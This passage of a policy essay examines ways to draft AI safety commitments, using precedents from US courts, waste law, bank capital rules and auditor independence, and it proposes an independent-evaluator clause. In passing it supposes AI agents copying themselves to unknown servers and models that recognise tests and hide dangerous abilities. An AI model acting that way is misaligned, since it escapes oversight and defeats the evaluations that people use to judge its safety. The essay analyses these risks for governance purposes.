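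This remedy would have been little help with the EU's late AI rules. The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems within four months of missing the deadline, whereas Sweden waited seventeen months just for a judgment. Nobody could have brought this action over the technical standards, because CEN and CENELEC are private associations and the Commission had no duty to write a substitute.

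### When judges strike down the sanction

If a regulator punishes a company under an undefined trigger, a court can cancel the penalty, because the US Constitution requires laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside about $1.24 million in fines against television stations that had briefly shown nudity in a police drama, because the broadcasting regulator had tightened its policy after the broadcast. An AI regulator that defined "too dangerous" in June and fined a company for a model released that March would risk having the fine set aside for the same reason.

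Vague words don't always make a law invalid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to apply those words to an imagined typical version of each crime and the Court had repeatedly failed to give them a settled meaning. The Court said it did not generally doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. "Serious and immediate danger", the trigger in the SAFE AI Act outline, would probably survive if officials applied it to a specific model and the evidence about that model.

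A stop order is also easier to defend than a fine for past conduct. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would pay the daily penalty for defying an order, by which time it would know what officials wanted. The order still has to be clear. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order gave no usable standard for what was reasonable. If Bonta wins, an order telling OpenAI to test its models "safely" could fail for the same reason.

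Judges can also object that a legislature has handed over too much of its power. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president ban certain oil shipments because Congress had given him no guidance on when to do it. An AI statute that let a minister stop any model at any time would look similar. But the Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal statute on this ground since 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme against the same challenge. It now more often interprets broad powers narrowly, and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it required clear authorization from Congress for rules of great economic and political importance. A court could therefore block an order to take a widely used model offline if the order relied on a vague power.

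The EU's legislature must likewise settle the essential elements of a law itself. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled a Council decision on patrolling sea borders because it gave border guards powers, such as stopping and seizing ships, that only the legislature could authorise. The court left the rules in place until lawmakers replaced them. Under this principle, a legislature could let experts set the test for a shutdown, but it would have trouble letting them decide whether anyone should have the power to order one.

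AI companies have already brought constitutional challenges to state laws. In December 2025, xAI sued to overturn California's law on training data, which requires developers to publish "high-level" summaries of the data they use (Goodwin, 2026). The law lists twelve categories of information that a summary must include. Without that list, developers would have to guess how much to disclose. xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026 (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*).

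## Which ways of drafting keep an unfinished commitment in force?

Courts rarely supply a missing threshold, so drafters who postpone one need another way to make sure that someone sets it, or that people have some protection until then. The most useful evidence comes from American waste and banking law, where Congress changed what would happen if officials did nothing.

### What a deadline does by itself

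The simplest device is a deadline for writing the later rules. *Deadlines In Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) compares US agency rules that had a deadline, set by Congress or a court, with rules that had none. It uses entries from 1983 to 2003 in a list that agencies publish twice a year of the rules they are working on. Agencies tended to finish rules with deadlines sooner, but the difference was modest. For these rules, they were also more likely to skip the usual step of asking for public comments first.

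Congress didn't assign deadlines at random, so the study may misstate their effect. It understates the effect if Congress sets deadlines mainly for rules it expects agencies to delay, and overstates it if Congress sets them mainly for rules with strong support. Losing public comment is a drawback in either case, and the European standards bodies accepted a similar one when they planned to skip a formal vote on late AI standards.

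Mastrodimos (2023) reports that federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. Missed deadlines are therefore common, but the failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many deadlines agencies met. The Dodd-Frank count is more informative because it includes the share met. After three years, regulators had met at most 38 percent of the deadlines that had passed.

A deadline alone is weak because missing it has no automatic consequence. Someone may sue, but a judge will often grant more time. An agency with many deadlines also has to choose which to meet first. Mastrodimos cites a court's count of at least 44 in a single 1984 law for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A drafter with ten missing details should therefore set dates for the two or three that matter most.

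### The waste ban that began unless the EPA acted

The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, which gave the EPA so many deadlines, also contained a stronger device, requirements that would take effect automatically. Congress had told the agency in 1976 to regulate hazardous waste, and by 1984 many members thought it was unable or unwilling to write all the necessary rules. In a statement on the day President Reagan signed the amendments, EPA (1984) noted both their "numerous tight deadlines" and the many automatic requirements.

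The best known of these automatic requirements were bans on disposing of wastes in landfills or elsewhere on land. Congress set successive fixed dates for different groups of wastes, and one of them, "32 months after November 8, 1984", is still in the U.S. Code. Companies could keep disposing of a waste on land only if the EPA found a method safe, or if it set a treatment standard and they treated the waste to meet it. People called the bans "hammers" because they would take effect if the EPA did nothing.

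| Wastes | When the hammer would fall | What the EPA did |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Published its rule the day before |
| A list taken from California's rules | 8 July 1987 | Published its rule that day |
| First third of the remaining wastes | 8 August 1988, with a milder restriction | Finished standards for some of them |
| Second third | 8 June 1989, with a milder restriction | Finished standards for some of them |
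| Final third, and anything left over | 8 May 1990 | Signed its rule that day |

The milder restriction let a company keep using a landfill if the site met stricter construction rules and the company certified that it had found no practical treatment. The EPA left many wastes under that restriction until 1990, when a full ban would have replaced it.

The hammers changed what industry stood to gain from delay. Suppose a factory would spend $5 million a year to treat its solvents, and would lose $20 million a year if it had no legal way to bury them. Under an ordinary law, every year without a standard saves the factory $5 million, so it has a reason to delay the standard. Under the 1984 law, every year without a standard costs it $15 million more than having one, so it has a reason to want the standard on time, though it may still lobby for a weak one.

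Congress set other deadlines in the same law without an automatic ban. It gave the EPA until March 1985 to issue standards for certain underground tanks, and the agency missed that date. It also gave the EPA six months to decide how to treat any waste it later added to its hazardous list. The agency fell behind on those decisions too, and the Environmental Defense Fund sued. The same officials were doing similar work under the same statute, so the hammer is a plausible reason why they finished some rules on the last possible day and others years late.

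This comparison may overstate how well the hammers worked. The EPA had limited staff, and it may have kept up with the wastes that faced a ban by neglecting the others. It also postponed some bans for up to two years, as Congress allowed, where the country lacked enough treatment plants. And a hammer can make an agency finish a rule without ensuring that the rule is good. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the 1990 rule because they let companies dilute some wastes without treating them adequately.

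Lawmakers can also remove a default before it takes effect, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. A company can remove a default from its own policy even more easily, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise either to write the tests for each safety level in advance or to stop training.

The default therefore has to be bad enough that companies want the rule, but tolerable enough that lawmakers will let it take effect. If a law would shut down every AI model when an agency missed a deadline, lawmakers would probably change or repeal it in the month before. A more credible law would let existing models stay on sale but forbid new ones until the agency set a threshold. Hospitals could then keep using the systems they had, while developers would lose money each day the threshold was delayed.

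### When a bank's capital falls to 2 percent

A safeguard can fail because its rule is postponed, but also because officials decline to use a finished rule, as American regulators did in the 1980s when they let insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many lost more money, and taxpayers covered much of the cost.

Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories by their capital. Capital is roughly the owners' own money, and it absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurance fund do. A bank that becomes "undercapitalized" must limit its growth and normally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. If its capital falls further, its regulator must impose stricter measures.

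A bank reaches the last category when its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets or less. Tangible equity is, broadly, what the owners would have left after paying the bank's debts, without counting assets such as goodwill. The regulator then has 90 days to put the bank into receivership, which usually means closing or selling it, or conservatorship, which means taking over its management. The regulator can choose another course only if it documents why that would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation agrees.

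The regulator keeps some discretion but has to justify a delay rather than a closure. Most of the proposed AI shutdown powers instead let officials act but never require them to.

The system had its first severe test in the financial crisis, when more than 300 banks failed between 2008 and 2010. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in a 2011 review that every bank that went through prompt corrective action for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process.

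The GAO's main explanation was that capital ratios are a late sign of trouble. Suppose a bank has assets of $1 billion on its books and tangible equity of $20 million, or 2 percent. If it has not yet recorded $60 million of likely loan losses, it is really $40 million short. Regulators who close it within 90 days will have followed the rule, but the fund will still lose money. The GAO tested other indicators, including earnings, loan quality and concentration in risky sectors, and found that most gave earlier warning.

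The system may still have been useful despite these findings. Regulators told the GAO that it made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to raise capital. A study of banks that crossed the threshold would miss those that avoided crossing it by raising capital.

Officials who enforce a precise threshold can also be tempted to help a company meet it. In May 2008, the Californian lender IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company. Its regulator let it count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept IndyMac in the top capital category and spared it restrictions on some kinds of deposit. IndyMac failed that July. A precise measure can also miss a serious weakness. Silicon Valley Bank still met its capital requirements in March 2023, when customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, but its official ratios left out most of the fall in the value of its bonds.

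For AI, a trigger that counts deaths or dollars resembles a capital ratio, because it is met only after the harm has happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a five-level scale that starts from normal operation and gives earlier warnings. At level 1, signs of lost control appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 2, they appear in isolated incidents in real use or in several research findings that point the same way. The scale is meant for monitoring, so to make it work like the banking law, a drafter would have to attach a compulsory action to each level, such as a report to the regulator within two days at level 1 and a freeze on new customers at level 2.

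### Temporary thresholds and expiry dates

If nobody knows the right threshold yet, drafters can adopt a provisional one that binds until someone replaces it. The EU's provisional criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals gave the public some protection in this way while the final criteria were late.

An interim threshold can easily become permanent. If it is loose, companies have no reason to help replace it. As with the waste ban, a drafter can give them a reason by making the interim figure strict. The invented developer, for example, could pause at two successful novices out of fifty until a two-year study produced a better figure. If its staff believed the right figure was five, they would have a reason to pay for the study and finish it quickly. The evidence for interim thresholds is weaker than for the hammers, because there are few cases and nobody has compared them with similar commitments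 that had no interim threshold.

An expiry date can protect people or expose them to risk, depending on what expires. The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme required high-risk chemical plants to keep security plans, and Congress had to renew it periodically. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The programme lapsed on 28 July, and inspectors lost their authority to enforce it.

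As with the hammers, an expiry date helps whoever benefits if no one acts, so it suits exemptions, postponements and emergency orders better than safeguards. An order to shut down a model could end after fourteen days unless an official renewed it and published the evidence. A company's right to use a looser threshold could end after a year unless an evaluator confirmed that it was still justified. Both would force whoever wants the exceptional measure to keep making the case for it.

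### Who pays the person who decides?

The evidence on decision-makers who have a stake in the answer is unusually good. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a randomised trial with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For half the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

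Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the reformed system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model.

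AI companies mostly choose and pay their own evaluators. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each committed at least $1 billion over five years to evaluating frontier models from inside the companies that build them, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now but would like governments or a pooled fund to pay eventually. At the time, METR was discussing an arrangement that METR itself would fund.

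On the same day, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The conditions bar an AI company from owning or governing its evaluator, having other significant business with it, or making payment depend on the findings. Accenture would have trouble meeting the condition on other business, because it also helps companies adopt Anthropic's models. The signatories want several evaluators in each company, protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if they report something unflattering.

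Auditors also have an interest in these rules. Avani Desai, who heads Schellman, a company that sells AI assessments, complains in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the White House accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone from an auditing company, adds that proper standards would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers would gain if the accord required credentials their companies already have, but the conflict Desai describes, in which a firm helps design a company's controls and then approves them, is a real danger.

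It is hard to find fully independent evaluators because few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of those people have worked for a developer, hold shares in one or hope to be hired by one. A strict independence rule could leave almost nobody to do the work, while a loose one would admit evaluators whom the company can influence. Drafters can reduce the problem by requiring evaluators to disclose their ties and having different organisations check each other's work.

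### Published reasons and rehearsals

A duty to publish reasons makes a weakened threshold visible. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy lets outsiders trace how its promise to pause disappeared, but it did not prevent the change. British listed companies have had a similar duty since the 1990s. They must follow a code of good governance or explain why they don't. Researchers found that many of the explanations were boilerplate and that some companies gave none.

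Published reasons would be more useful if the company had to give them before a change takes effect, whereas California's SB 53 allows 30 days afterwards. The company should also have to state which past results would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. An AI developer could still raise its cutoff from two novices to five, for example, but it would have to disclose that its last model had scored three.

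Rehearsals test the parts of a commitment that nobody can check by reading it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied what would happen if human oversight failed to restrain a general-purpose AI system. They found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response to such an incident. Developers' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk, and governments had no common framework for analysing one.

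Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write down how staff should escalate a warning and practise the procedure regularly. They also want governments to consider compulsory reporting and to set up protected channels for employees who report dangers. Suppose an engineer notices at 2 a.m. that an agent has copied itself to an unknown server. A written procedure might tell her to call the duty manager, who then has thirty minutes to reach an executive able to stop the service. A drill could reveal that the executive's deputy has no password, or that the cloud provider's emergency number connects to a sales office.

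Governments can also rehearse their own decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security and had to recommend a response.

A drill achieves little if nobody has to fix the problems it reveals. In October 2016 British officials held Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. They concluded that the country was not adequately prepared and made 22 recommendations. The government had completed fewer than half of them when Covid-19 arrived more than three years later. A commitment to hold drills should therefore say what follows a failed one. For example, if a developer fails to shut down its agent within the promised thirty minutes, the commitment could give it a month to correct the fault and repeat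 the drill, and bar it from giving the agent to new customers until it passes.

### The accord's auditor clause, rewritten

Most of these drafting devices could apply to the White House accord's clause on external auditors. The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies have since added only a date for hiring an auditor.

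A fuller clause might read:

> We will pay into a common fund. Its trustees may not work for, own shares in or do business with any of us. By 31 March 2027 they will assign each of us an evaluator and pay it a fixed fee, whatever it finds. No company will release a new frontier model until the trustees have assigned it an evaluator. The evaluator may use any system, read any record and question any employee that our own senior risk staff can, except for customers' private data. It may report to our board at any time. It will publish its first report by 30 June 2027. We will have fourteen days to ask it to remove trade secrets, private data or details that would help an attacker, and it may say publicly what it removed. If the evaluator finds that a model has caused a control incident, as federal agencies defined that term in October 2026, or that a safeguard in our published policy is not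 working, we will not release the model or give it to more of our staff until the evaluator confirms that we have fixed the fault. We will not release any new frontier model before the evaluator has reported on it. If the evaluator has had full access for 45 days and has not reported, the trustees will have fifteen days to obtain a report from someone else. After that we may release the model, with a public notice that no independent evaluator has assessed it.

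Each addition has a price, and somebody would object to it.

| Addition | What it would cost | Who would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Owner: trustees who choose and pay the evaluator | The evaluators' fees, and each company's freedom to choose | Companies that already have an evaluator they like, and auditing firms that sell to them |
| Date: assignment by March, first report by June | Less time to recruit experts, so the first reports may be shallow | Evaluators short of staff, and developers planning a spring release |
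| Access: the same as senior risk staff | A greater danger of leaks, and staff time spent answering questions | Security teams, lawyers, and researchers guarding new methods |
| Trigger: a control incident or failed safeguard | Delayed releases, some of them after false alarms | Product and sales teams, and investors |
| Default: no report, no release for up to 60 days | Lost revenue when an evaluator is slow | Developers in a close race with a company that has not signed |

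The fees would be the smallest of these costs for a large developer. Anthropic's commitment comes to at least $200 million a year, or 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion annually. Smaller developers would need a lower contribution. Desai warns that assessments too expensive for small companies would leave gaps in the market.

Delay could cost much more. If a new model would bring in $10 million a day, waiting 45 days to release it would cost $450 million in sales, though the company would recover part of that later. An evaluator who had followed the model during training could do much of the work before the model was finished and might then need only ten more days, which would cost $100 million. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to give evaluators early access, and the clause strengthens that reason by starting the 45 days only once access is complete.

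The two defaults deliberately treat delay differently. If the trustees assign nobody, releases stop until they do, which gives the companies a reason to set up the fund quickly. If the evaluator is late despite having full access, the company can eventually release its model. Blocking release until the evaluator finished would protect the public better, but it would let a slow or hostile evaluator stop a company indefinitely, and probably no chief executive would sign it. As drafted, a dangerous model could reach customers unassessed. A drafter who found that risk intolerable could remove the final sentence and accept fewer signatures.

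The trigger would cause fewer disputes than a phrase such as "unacceptable risk", because federal agencies have already defined a control incident. It would still miss agents that outsiders have tricked, and a company could weaken the part about failed safeguards by deleting a safeguard from its policy. The drafters could prevent such deletions from mattering by tying the trigger to the policy as it stood when the evaluator first received the model.

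Even the fuller clause would not be legally binding unless the companies put it into a contract or Congress passed a law, but a journalist could check on 1 July whether six reports existed.

### What carries over badly to AI

Bank examiners have used similar capital ratios for decades, but a test of an AI model can become useless soon after someone writes it, as Anthropic's quick biology tests did. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every six months. If officials take two years to turn a test of that length into a rule, models will by then complete tasks sixteen times as long as those the officials had in mind.

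Drafters can fix the procedure for updating a test more firmly than the test itself. They could name the people who revise it, require a review every three months and keep the old threshold in force until the new one is ready. Some auditors have begun to work this way. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. That schedule would suit a developer's published tests better than a statute that needs a new vote for every change.

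Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests, and that detection relies heavily on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited outside checking. Repeating a test reduces random error, but it helps much less when a model recognises the test. If a model has an independent 20 percent chance of hiding a dangerous ability in each test, it will hide that ability in all three of three tests less than 1 percent of the time. If it recognises the test and hides the ability every time, even a hundred tests will not reveal it.

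The GAO's finding about banks suggests using several kinds of evidence as a partial remedy. A trigger could combine test scores, staff reports and records of what agents did in real use. Drafters can also decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive test result. A commitment could require the stricter safeguards whenever a result is unclear, as Anthropic chose to do in 2025. The company would then bear the burden of the uncertainty and have a reason to develop better tests.

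The lack of past AI disasters is harder to solve by drafting. The GAO could compare hundreds of failed banks with banks that survived and see which indicators had given early warning. There is no comparable set of AI catastrophes, and their absence is limited evidence of safety. If developers had released a hundred similar models without a catastrophe, the risk could still be about 3 percent per release, because at that rate a hundred releases would pass without one about 5 percent of the time (0.97^100).

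There is also little agreement among specialists to rely on instead. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to assess eleven categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in early 2025. The experts expressed limited optimism, but they answered before the break-ins of 2026 and before any state had passed a law on frontier models.

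Near misses, such as the 80 or more losses of control cited in California's complaint against OpenAI, are the most promising substitute because there are far more of them. If every developer recorded them in the same format, evaluators could check which warning signs had appeared beforehand and adjust the thresholds accordingly. Companies would resist that too, since each report could become evidence in a lawsuit. US aviation addresses a similar fear by having NASA, which cannot punish anyone, collect confidential reports and remove the pilots' names.
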